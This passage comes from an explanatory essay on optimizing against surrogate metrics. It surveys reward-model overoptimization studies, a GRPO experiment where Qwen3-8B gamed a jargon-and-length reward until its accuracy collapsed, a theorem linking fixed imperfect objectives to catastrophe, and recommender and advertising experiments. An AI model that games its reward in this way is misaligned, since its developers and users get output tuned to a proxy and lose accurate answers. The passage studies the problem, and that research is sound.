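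It isn't clear whether surrogate errors on platforms are heavy-tailed. Sampling noise in a test with a million users is usually close to normal, so heavy tails would have to come from a few interventions for which the surrogate is far off. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which score an AI system's answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. For one of them, the scores of 16,000 answers from a language model looked roughly normal. They also searched for text with extreme scores and found none high enough to suggest a heavy tail, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

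Even when errors have light tails, stronger selection may not keep raising the average true effect if the error depends on the true effect. Kwa and colleagues give an example where only candidates with true effects between −1 and 1 have any error, which is normal with mean zero and variance 4. Only these candidates can get a very high score by luck, so they eventually dominate the top scores, and the average true effect stays bounded. It approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because candidates near the top of that range need a smaller error to reach the same score.

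Stronger search makes the outcome worse only if the surrogate's errors tend to occur together with harmful effects, as in the route model. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works like the animated like button, raising the surrogate by 10 and lowering the outcome by 1, while the other 999 behave as in the first example. The table shows the average result of picking the candidate with the highest surrogate score.

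| Candidates compared | Surrogate, noise only | Outcome, noise only | Surrogate, with harmful candidates | Outcome, with harmful candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 10.00 | −1.00 |

A team that compares two versions at a time would rarely encounter a harmful candidate, but a learner that compares 10,000 will almost certainly pick one. Past validation could easily miss the harmful candidates too. If past tests drew from the same pool, 200 tests would have an 82% chance of including none. Even 1,098 arms, the number in the Netflix study of the surrogate index, would include none a third of the time.

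### When a prediction model picks the winner

A surrogate index is a prediction model, and its errors are often largest for combinations of user and intervention that are rare in the data. A learner that maximizes the prediction tends to select those combinations. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) uses a simulation of refugee resettlement to measure how large the resulting overestimate can be.

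Resettlement agencies decide which city each refugee goes to, and researchers have proposed using past employment records to make better matches. Published estimates of the gain in employment range from 22% to 75%, but they come from the same kind of model that chose the matches. Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the problem with 43 locations, based on published statistics about refugees in the United States. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of two numbers, one for the person and one for the location, so no location suited one refugee better than another. Since every location was filled to capacity, no matching could change the expected employment rate.

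Bastani and colleagues trained three types of model on 33,000 simulated refugees, used each model to assign 1,000 new refugees, and then used the same model to predict how much employment would rise. Over 250 repetitions, gradient-boosted trees, the method behind one of the published estimates, gave a spurious gain of around 60%. The other two methods gave smaller spurious gains, but Bastani and colleagues caution that the ranking means little because other versions of the simulation produced larger biases for those two. They say their result shows only that this way of evaluating matching policies can report large gains where none exist, not that the real policies fail.

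A model can be accurate on average and still be unsafe to maximize, as a second example from the paper shows. Suppose the outcome rises steadily with the size of a treatment, reaches 1 at a size of 0.99, and then drops to 0 at a size of 1. A straight line fits this well almost everywhere, with a mean squared error of at most about 0.02. But the line is highest at 1, so anyone who maximizes it chooses a treatment with a predicted outcome of 0.995 and a true outcome of 0. The average error is low because the line fails only in a small region, but maximizing the prediction leads to a treatment in that region.

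Training one model to choose the policy and another to evaluate it doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Suppose nearly all past refugees went to one city, and English speakers found work more often. The records contain too few people elsewhere to show whether English helps everywhere or only in that city. A common type of regression splits the advantage between the two explanations, and will do so again when fitted to a second sample. Both models will then predict that sending English speakers to that city raises employment, even if English helps equally everywhere.

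An unbiased method uses only refugees whose actual location matched the proposed one and gives more weight to unlikely matches. In the simulation, its estimates were too noisy to be informative because there were 43 possible locations and few refugees matched. A platform could have the same problem if it has enough data to fit a good index but too few examples of each policy choice to check the policies chosen using that index.

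### Optimizing against a reward model

The simulation produced a false gain but no loss, since no assignment could change employment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports an early controlled experiment in which more search eventually made results worse. It studied the reward models used to train chat assistants. A developer asks people to compare pairs of answers, trains a reward model to predict their choices, and then trains the assistant to score well on that model. The reward model is in effect a surrogate for human judgement.

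Checking against human judgement at every stage would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the people. They called it the "gold" model. The experiment went as follows:

1. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, scored pairs of answers to produce 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers held back for testing.
2. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer the gold model preferred.
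3. They optimized a language model against each smaller reward model, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

To measure search strength, they used the distance from the starting policy,

d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the optimized policy, π₀ is the starting policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over answers from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is to give that answer than the old one. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, so the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a d of about 2.4.

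The earlier calculation gives a useful comparison. With independent normal noise, the surrogate's gain is between 1.8 and 1.9 times d in every row of the table, and the outcome's gain is half that. A plot of the outcome against d would therefore be almost a straight line. The gold scores instead rose, reached a peak and fell while the smaller model's scores kept rising. The formulas that fitted them best were

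R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where R is the gain in the gold score and α and β are constants estimated from the data. The constant β determines how quickly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

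They think that ordinary noise mostly affects α, and that β mostly reflects answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would learn to favour length, and the policy would eventually write answers so long that extra length no longer helped. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment didn't separate the two causes. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view. Because the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, they suspect that the decline in gold scores came from errors that depend on quality.

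The gold score came from a model, so the experiment tests one model as a surrogate for another. All the reward models shared the GPT-3 architecture, and their errors may have been more alike than those of a model and a person. If so, the gap between a reward model and a person could be wider. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what people choose in a comparison and what they want. The curve's rise and fall is probably a better guide to other settings than the particular values of α and β.

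### Larger models, retraining and newer methods

Better reward models delayed the decline. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size had little effect on where gold scores peaked, with policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reaching their highest scores at almost the same distance.

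Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons should also help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds

β d log k

to the final gold score under reinforcement learning. The peak then moves k times further out and becomes k times as high. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up. It is a calculation and not an experimental result, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become very short. Retraining also leaves the part of the gap that comes through α unchanged.

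Direct alignment algorithms are newer training methods that learn from preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that they show a similar rise and fall in answer quality. The formula d(α − β log d) fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between distance and quality but didn't remove the decline, and may have made it worse. The "true" score again came from a model, GPT-4, which judged which answers were better.

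Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used GRPO, a recent form of reinforcement learning, to train the open language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. The surrogate reward used for training counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. They separately recorded a true reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Over the second half of training, the surrogate reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%.

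The fall in accuracy came almost entirely from missing answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90% to 10.9%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the reward kept rising with length beyond that limit. The model filled the space with legal prose, so the limit often cut off the answer line at the end. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. A test with a longer limit would show whether it did.

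The average true reward also had little room to fall. It was only 0.10 before training, when the model got 50% of the test questions right and 40% wrong. A model that gives no answers scores about as well as one that guesses, so someone who looked only at this average would have missed most of the damage.

The study shows that a recent method will still maximize an irrelevant reward if given one. But nobody had validated this reward against correct answers, so the result provides little evidence about how far a learner can safely optimize a surrogate that performed well in past experiments.

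### When more search still helps

More search keeps helping, though ever more slowly, when errors are independent and light-tailed. It helps even more when a few interventions have enormous true effects and the errors are modest, because the highest scores then mostly belong to interventions that work very well. Chou and colleagues cite research that recommends running many small, noisy experiments when the effects of innovations are heavy-tailed in this way.

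Even when the curve turns down, the peak may be far away. In the best-of-n formula with invented values of α = 0.9 and β = 0.15, the outcome improves until d = 3, which means picking the best of about 22,000 answers. It falls below its starting level only after d = 6, which would require about 10¹⁶ answers. Generating that many is impractical, so best-of-n sampling here would always beat the starting policy in practice. Reinforcement learning can take a policy much further from where it started, but the two methods' distances are not directly comparable, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger d to achieve the same improvement in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

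In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a theorem that seems to suggest a developer can always find some amount of search that helps. They first argue that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed, imperfect objective will tend to cause a catastrophe. That result assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. A second version allows outcomes to share a value within groups, but not across them. Independence seems a poor description of most platforms, where two slightly different rankings usually have similar effects.

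Their theorem on limiting capability, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", concerns a system that chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximize

λ × (expected surrogate reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ is the starting distribution, which picks at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's true preferences. A larger λ means stronger search. However tightly we limit the information a surrogate can carry about the true reward, some surrogate within that limit and some positive λ will make the system do better than P₀ on average. The theorem holds if there are finitely many policies and outcomes, some of the starting policies may really be better than others, and the system knows how its environment works.

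The theorem shows only that a suitable surrogate exists, so a particular surrogate, such as one a company has already validated, may still fail at every level of search. For very small λ, the change in the true reward is approximately λ times the covariance between the surrogate and the true reward across the policies the learner starts with (P₀). Weak search therefore increases the true reward if this covariance is positive and reduces it if the covariance is negative.

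Past experiments may give the wrong sign for that relation, as they do in the likes example, because designers had rarely varied the prompts. If a learner starts with options whose prompts vary as much as their songs, even the weakest search will lower retention.

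## Evidence from recommender systems

The most informative test of this argument would be a direct case, in which a company checked a surrogate against past data, trained a learner to raise it, and then measured the long-term outcome. In an indirect case, an intervention moved short-term and long-term measures in opposite directions, but nobody had trained a learner on a validated surrogate. Indirect cases show that such interventions exist, but they are weak evidence about how often a learner would find them.

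Recommender systems choose the posts, videos or songs that each user sees. Most large platforms rank items mainly by predicted engagement, the estimated chance that a user will click, like, comment or share. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), an essay on social media ranking, company leaders value engagement mostly because it leads to retention, and would give up a lot of engagement to have more daily users.

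### Three indirect cases

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the public evidence on ranking. It followed a workshop with 18 participants, most from large platforms, and includes one reversal at Facebook and one at YouTube. *Notifications* (Analytics at Meta, 2023) describes another reversal, from an experiment in which Facebook sent people only a few notifications.

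| Intervention | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout group's after three months |
| Facebook sent only a few notifications | Time spent down at first | Usage higher after a year |

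Quality terms in a ranking formula raise or lower an item's score based on how good it is, regardless of who sees it. At Facebook, the largest effects came from switching off the terms that demoted clickbait and links to "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to show ads.

In all three cases the early measure was an autosurrogate or something close to it. Watch time at three weeks wrongly predicted the direction of change in watch time at three months, although the metric was the same. None of the accounts mentions the company validating the early measure on past experiments, so they don't show whether validation would have revealed the problem.

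The likely cause is that people take time to learn what a service is like. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline finds out only afterwards that the article is dull, and may be disappointed many times before opening the app less often. Analysts at Meta give a similar explanation for notifications. Sending fewer of them immediately reduced the visits they prompted, but with fewer interruptions, people gradually started visiting more on their own initiative.

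People rather than learners chose all three interventions. At YouTube and in the notification experiment, staff accepted a short-term loss and waited long enough to see it reverse. A learner rewarded for three weeks of watch time would have learned to promote the trashy videos. The Facebook holdout is closest to what a learner would do, because removing quality terms makes a feed depend more on predicted engagement.

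The later results are also thinly documented. Facebook's comes from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and YouTube's from an executive quoted in a business book. There is no public figure for how far activity eventually fell or rose in any of the three cases. A ranking system can also change a good deal in two years. Sigerson and colleagues warn that many long experiments test an intervention that the company keeps updating, so results from the first month and the second year may not measure the effect of the same intervention.

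Still, these are probably not isolated cases. *Ranking by engagement* reports that Facebook demotes several kinds of content that get high engagement but give people a bad experience, including scraped posts and exaggerated headlines. In most cases, experiments confirmed that the demotion increased long-run retention. The essay doesn't give the number of experiments.

### What engagement ranking has achieved

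If optimizing engagement usually damaged retention, users with unranked feeds should stay longer. The opposite happens. Several platforms have given random groups of users a feed that shows posts mostly in order of time, and Cunningham and colleagues report the results:

- At Facebook in 2018, time spent was 3% lower after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended.
- In experiments in 2020, time spent averaged 20% lower on Facebook and 10% lower on Instagram over three months.
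- In a Twitter experiment that began in 2016, users with chronological feeds had about 38% fewer impressions a day, according to a 2022 paper.

*Ranking by engagement* reports that engagement ranking typically leads to 1% to 9% more daily users in the long run, with larger gains in time spent.

These experiments are close to direct cases, because a feed ranked by predicted engagement is a policy that maximizes a surrogate, and the companies measured what happened over months or years. But there is no public record that anyone had first validated engagement against retention on past experiments, and doing so in detail would be hard. A typical ranking formula is at its core a weighted sum of predicted clicks, likes, comments and so on, much like a surrogate index. Cunningham and colleagues say that finding the weights that maximize retention takes many large, long experiments, so platforms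 can test only a small fraction of the possible combinations, and that the industry has no agreed method.

The ranked feeds also included quality terms, and the chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters. The experiments therefore show that engagement ranking with corrections beats a feed with very little ranking. Facebook's integrity holdout removed some of the corrections, and activity eventually fell. Engagement seems to be a good enough surrogate to beat a chronological feed for years, but a platform shouldn't maximize it alone.

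A Facebook analysis from 2020 suggests that quality is lowest among the posts with the most engagement. The company had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Users rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, "bad" more often than average and "good" less often. This fits the earlier argument that under strong search, the highest scores go disproportionately to candidates with large errors.

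The way the ranking selects posts could also explain this pattern. Suppose engagement and quality are unrelated among all the posts people write, but the ranking penalizes low quality. A bad post then reaches people only if its predicted engagement is very high, while a good post can reach them with less. Among the posts people see, the most engaging ones will therefore be worse on average. *Ranking by engagement* raises this problem about a similar Facebook analysis.

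Low quality in this sense does not always mean low retention, either. The essay distinguishes clickbait, spam and scams, which usually hurt retention, from "sensitive" content such as nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics. Demoting sensitive content often reduces retention, so a learner that promotes it may harm users or society while raising the long-term outcome that the company measures. This problem is serious, but it comes from the choice of outcome, so a better surrogate for retention would not reduce it.

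### Netflix and YouTube change the reward

Netflix engineers have seen learned policies do well on the reward they were trained to maximize but badly in experiments. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe the recommender as a contextual bandit, a learner that picks a recommendation using what it knows about the member and adjusts its policy according to the response. Netflix's main goal is retention, but the team considers it impractical as a reward by itself, so they use a proxy reward built from signals such as whether the member played a show, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up.

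Better input features or a better neural network often improve the model's score on past data, but in Netflix's A/B tests of the improved model, measures of long-term satisfaction are often flat and sometimes worse. Pan and colleagues say this usually happens because the proxy reward isn't fully aligned with long-term satisfaction. They give no numbers or test lengths.

They then treat the improvement to the model as genuine, keep it, and adjust the reward until the A/B test comes out positive. So a reward that was adequate for the old model can be inadequate for a better one, as one would expect if a more capable learner finds more of the ways in which the surrogate and the outcome differ.

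The same pattern could arise without any misalignment, because the higher score was computed on historical data. A model can show a gain on such data that disappears with real users, as in the refugee simulation by Bastani and colleagues. Measuring the proxy reward in the A/B tests too would distinguish the two explanations. If the reward rises and satisfaction doesn't, the reward is misaligned with satisfaction.

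Netflix's process is close to a direct case, but it doesn't validate the reward before training. Its engineers form a hypothesis about what members value, define a reward, train a policy on it and only then run an A/B test, so the test validates that particular policy. The Netflix index that matched 63-day conclusions so well was instead used to judge experiment arms that already existed.

YouTube made a larger change in 2012, when it switched its recommender's training objective from clicks to a combination of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. The effect sizes and the length of the comparison aren't public. This is also close to direct evidence, since the old recommender was a learner with clicks as its reward, but there is no public sign that YouTube had validated clicks on experiments before using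 them. The result shows that the new reward was better for retention than the old one, but not that the click-trained recommender was worse than having no recommender.

Watch time also had weaknesses, as the trashy videos showed. YouTube later began asking some viewers in surveys what they thought of a video. Few people answer, so the company trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and it uses those predictions in ranking.

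A predicted survey answer is another surrogate. One platform at the workshop said its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explain about 4% of the variation. Several platforms had at least one survey model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention, but other surveys showed no such correlation. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence that using survey answers in ranking improves retention, so nobody outside YouTube can tell how much this last step helped. Surveys can also mislead. *Ranking by engagement* notes that people often rate misinformation as "informative".

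### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. The internal documents support a more limited conclusion than that of later accounts, which often present MSI as the standard example of a metric that backfired.

*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, describes how Facebook chose the metric in little more than a month. The company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also predicted how many more original posts people would write after getting a few more likes or comments, based on experiments that had given some posts this extra feedback. In the resulting formula, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without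 text 5, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook reduced the points for more distant relationships, multiplying them by 0.3 for strangers. A spokeswoman said that the company tested the scale three times on some of its users before launch.

Experiments did inform the surrogate, meaningful social interactions (MSI), which makes this closer to a direct case than most. But they linked receiving feedback to writing more posts, and didn't show that ranking the feed to maximize MSI would keep people on Facebook or improve their well-being.

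The documents record these results:

- Tests in August 2018 showed that the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, according to Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.
- An internal note from November 2019 found that MSI had been "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018.
- The same note said that MSI was already reducing daily use on Android phones in India by April 2018. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of MSI and video.
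- In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

Hagey and Horwitz say that time on the platform fell, as Mark Zuckerberg had publicly predicted, but the 2019 note lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose. Both may be true, since the first concerns the whole platform and the second only the feed.

By the company's own measures, raising MSI increased use in most places for about a year, then stopped producing gains. India is the only reported case where it clearly reduced daily use. The early-2019 conclusion means that raising MSI no longer increased use, but it doesn't show that raising MSI had begun to reduce use.

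The claim that MSI made Facebook angrier rests on different evidence. Data scientists at the company wrote that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts, and concluded that weighting reshares heavily amplified angry voices. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that divisive posts were going viral while other content had trouble spreading. A Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. These people had relevant knowledge, but publishers and parties had an interest in the outcome, and neither article reports a randomized comparison of anger with and without MSI. The best experimental evidence concerns one component, which favoured posts likely to attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing its weight for civic and health information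 reduced the spread of false content.

The evidence about users' experience is mixed. Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. But in a comparison with a holdout group that year, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. Another survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group.

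Those comparisons can't rule out harm, because both groups were reading posts from the same publishers and parties. If a party writes angrier posts to suit the new ranking, people in the holdout group see angrier posts too, so everyone could be worse off without any difference between the groups. Tests on a small share of users before launch would also have missed the effect, because publishers had little reason to change what they wrote until the new ranking reached most of their audience. This is a version of the problem Lucas described, with producers changing their behaviour in response to the policy.

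### Two direct cases with good results

In the clearest direct cases, the surrogate worked. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) looked for behaviour that predicts whether occasional users of a very large Google recommendation platform will become frequent ones. Only about 2.3% of 2 million occasional users had become frequent users after five months, so this change is too rare and too slow to serve as the reward for a single recommendation.

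The candidate metrics included how varied people's choices were, how often they returned to the same item and how much of each item they finished. A model trained on these behaviours in the first four weeks had an AUC of 0.69. Given one user who became a frequent user and one who didn't, it ranked the first higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among users with similar activity at the start, the AUC was between 0.57 and 0.63. The two most consistently useful predictors were the variety of topics a person consumed and the time between visits to the home page.

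Wang and colleagues then added each surrogate to the reward of a reinforcement-learning recommender. For variety, they used

new reward = old reward × exp[5 × (D_after − D_before)]

where D is the entropy of the topics a user has consumed over two weeks. Entropy is higher when someone's consumption is spread over more topics and more evenly among them. Suppose a user has watched five cooking videos and five about football, and each video has one topic. If she now watches a video about gardening, D rises from 0.69 to 0.93 and the reward for that recommendation is multiplied by about 3.3. If she watches another cooking video, D barely changes and the multiplier is 0.98.

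In live A/B tests, the recommender that rewarded variety did significantly better than the existing one on a measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visiting frequency. Its advantage grew during the experiment. Rewarding quick returns to the home page also made people visit more often, mainly those who had visited rarely. The paper plots the gains but doesn't state their size.

Nobody had validated these surrogates on past experiments. They came from usage records, where variety might simply result from using the service more. They still worked, which is evidence against any claim that training on a surrogate usually fails. However, one of the two long-term measures in the variety test was itself a proxy. Returning quickly to the home page is also very close to the outcome, visiting more often, so that surrogate's success is less surprising. And the learner never maximized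 the surrogate alone, since it received no reward for recommending a varied item that the user ignored.

The second success comes from Spotify's podcast recommendations. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) trained models on historical data to predict how strong a listening habit a person would form with a show. They combined these predictions with existing ones of whether the person would try the show. The researchers found that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to.

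In a 60-day A/B test at Spotify, the new method increased listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% among affected users. Some of that increase may have replaced other listening, but a larger experiment also found significant improvements across the whole app. The test is a direct case because the recommender chose shows by their predicted long-term listening, and Spotify then measured actual listening. As at Google, the prediction came from historical usage rather than past experiments.

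The size of the gain shows that choosing podcasts by their immediate appeal gave up a large long-term benefit, even if no A/B test would have shown a reversal of sign. The old recommendations may still have increased listening compared with showing podcasts at random.

### How rare reversals are

Most participants in the 2026 workshop on long-term evaluation thought sign reversals were rare. The participants also believed that reversals are overrepresented in published work, because a reversal makes a more interesting paper than two results that agree. This concern applies to the indirect cases above, and the same few examples appear repeatedly in the literature. Sigerson and colleagues take the Facebook holdout and the YouTube demotion from Cunningham and colleagues, and four people worked on both papers.

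Researchers at Microsoft wrote in 2012 that they couldn't find a single experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. Google's tests of a recommender and Netflix's 200 tests also showed good agreement about direction. Together with the workshop participants' experience, this is fairly strong evidence that a typical product change with a clear short-term benefit rarely does clear long-term harm.

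Microsoft's criterion counts only "clear" reversals, in which the short-run and long-run estimates are both statistically significant, so it can miss real ones. Suppose the true effect of a change is to raise a metric by two standard errors in the short run and lower it by two standard errors in the long run. Each estimate would be statistically significant only about half the time. Even if the two estimates were independent, both would be significant in only about 27% of such experiments, so the criterion would miss most reversals of that size. Since the same users contribute to both, the errors in the two estimates probably tend to go in the same direction, which would make reversals even harder to detect.

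Effects can also change a lot in size without changing sign. At Pinterest, an experiment with badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. In a YouTube experiment, the benefit of more varied home-page recommendations grew over more than four months. Workshop participants said that when a social network changes its ranking, the effect on daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, only about 15% of the final effect will be visible on day 7. A learner that compares changes by their first-week results could therefore select one like Pinterest's over one like YouTube's, even if the second would eventually do more good.

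Engineers propose most of the changes, but a change to a recommender is often a new or retrained model, so many of these experiments compare one learned policy with another. The rarity of reversals is therefore relevant evidence when a company modestly improves a learner and keeps roughly the same reward and range of options. Netflix's flat and negative results suggest that even then the benefit often does not appear.

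The record is much weaker evidence about a learner with a new reward or new kinds of intervention to choose from, because it mostly covers changes that people thought promising and includes few very large effects. Some companies reserve long-term holdouts for their most important changes, so the selection isn't all in one direction, but those are also changes that a company wanted to launch. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence about how effects develop over time, despite the broad agreement among participants.

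Where reversals occur matters more than their average rate. Participants said reversals are more common in some areas, including changes to content quality and relevance. Much of what a learner changes on a recommender is the quality and relevance of what people see. If it can gain more engagement from clickbait than from good recommendations, it will promote clickbait, and participants' general reassurance is least reliable for that kind of change.

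## Evidence from advertising, search, pricing and subscriptions

Besides content quality, the participants whom Sigerson and colleagues gathered named some pricing tests and "hyper-monetization" in games as areas where reversals are more common. A company that hyper-monetizes a game gets more money from its players now but loses players later.

Advertising raises a similar problem. When a service shows more ads, its revenue rises at once, but users may take months to learn to ignore the ads or to leave. The gain also comes only from the extra ads, while the loss affects every ad on the service. In an invented example, a search engine shows 10% more ads. The added ads are less relevant than the existing ones and get a quarter as many clicks each, so total clicks rise by 2.5%. Over the next few months, people become 3% less likely to click on any ad, which leaves total clicks about 0.6% lower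 than before the change (1.025 × 0.97 = 0.994). A two-week test would show most of the gain and little of the loss.

### Google and ad blindness

Google's researchers call this loss "ads blindness". They also found the opposite, "sightedness", where people who have seen good ads click more readily. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why an ordinary long A/B test measures both poorly. By the third month, the two groups behave differently partly because they are seeing different ads that day and partly because of what they have learned. The immediate effect is often much larger than the learned one and shifts with the seasons and changes to the system. Even a small shift can hide the learned effect, and the researchers found it practically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model.

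They changed the design of the experiment instead:

1. Before the test, both groups see the same ads, to check that they behave alike.
2. For several months, one group gets the new treatment, such as more ads, and the other doesn't.
3. Afterwards, both groups see the same ads again. Any remaining difference comes from what the first group learned during the test.

This method gives no results until the test is over. To track users' learning during the test, the researchers added a second treated group, drawn afresh each day from a large pool of users who otherwise saw the usual ads. On day 60, both treated groups see the same ads, but only the first has been seeing them for 60 days. If the first group clicks on 9.7% of ads and the fresh group on 10%, learning has reduced clicking by 3%.

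The researchers followed ten changes to the number of ads Google showed and how it ranked them. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, with about the same learning rate. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on the same work, attributes the direction of this shift to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were.

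Hohnhold and colleagues describe the learned effects as relatively small in general but strong on smartphones. Sigerson and colleagues report that in Google's mobile tests the effects were still growing after many weeks. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, though their post gives no figure for either benefit. A small learned effect can justify a large cut because it applies to every ad, as in the example above.

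These experiments are an indirect case, since people chose the changes. Google's next step is closer to a direct case, and it seems to have gone well. The researchers used their long studies to fit a model that predicts learned effects from immediately available measures of ad quality, and Google used these predictions in setting the objectives for its ads system. In 2011 it also changed the formula that ranks ads in its auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, and long-term studies were crucial in evaluating that change.

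The model predicted the effects of many different changes to which ads people saw, but the researchers found changes to the user interface much harder to model. They had very little data because each data point was a study that usually lasted about three months. Several of these studies tested similar changes. If an analyst fits a model to some of them and tests it on a near-copy, the model will look more accurate than it would be on a new kind of change. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore recommend accounting for these similarities when choosing which studies to hold back for testing. This also applies to any surrogate validated on a company's past experiments, since many of those will be variations on a few ideas.

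### Pandora's 21-month experiment

Pandora, a music service, plays audio ads to people who don't pay for a subscription. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million of its listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, had three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with one ad per break, two ads, or one and two alternately. The heaviest schedule allowed 12 ads an hour and the lightest three, but Pandora didn't always have a suitable ad for a break, so the heaviest group heard only a little over twice as many ads as the lightest. Each listener stayed on the same schedule throughout.

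People who heard more ads listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and were less likely to be listening at all in the final month. The effect was three times as large as a month-long experiment would have found. Sigerson and colleagues note that even effects measured at two months could more than double by the end of a year. Goli and colleagues suggest that people take time to notice a change in the number of ads because it is less obvious than a change in price. They also suggest that listening is a habit that weakens gradually.

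A month-long test would still have found the right direction, because more ads reduced listening from the start. But a company deciding how many ads to play has to weigh lost listening against extra revenue, and an error in the size of the loss can reverse that decision. Suppose one more ad an hour earns $1.00 per listener per year and, judging by the first month, costs $0.40 in lost listening, for a net gain of $0.60. If the eventual loss is three times as large, or $1.20, the company loses $0.20 instead. A learner that set the number of ads using first-month results would play too many.

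A company that knew the loss would triple could multiply its early estimate by three, but it would need a different multiplier for each outcome. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, in which the effect on listening took over a year to settle and the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

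In the first experiment, hearing more ads led more people to pay for the ad-free version. Observational estimates got the sign of this effect wrong, suggesting that more ads would reduce subscriptions. They also greatly overstated the loss of free listening. One likely reason is that the number of ads people hear depends partly on how much advertisers want to reach them, so listeners who hear many ads differ in other ways from those who hear few.

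Pandora's experiment is an indirect case at most, since no learner was involved and the effect on listening didn't reverse. It also doesn't show whether playing more ads was profitable overall. Goli and colleagues had agreed with Pandora's management not to discuss what the results meant for company policy.

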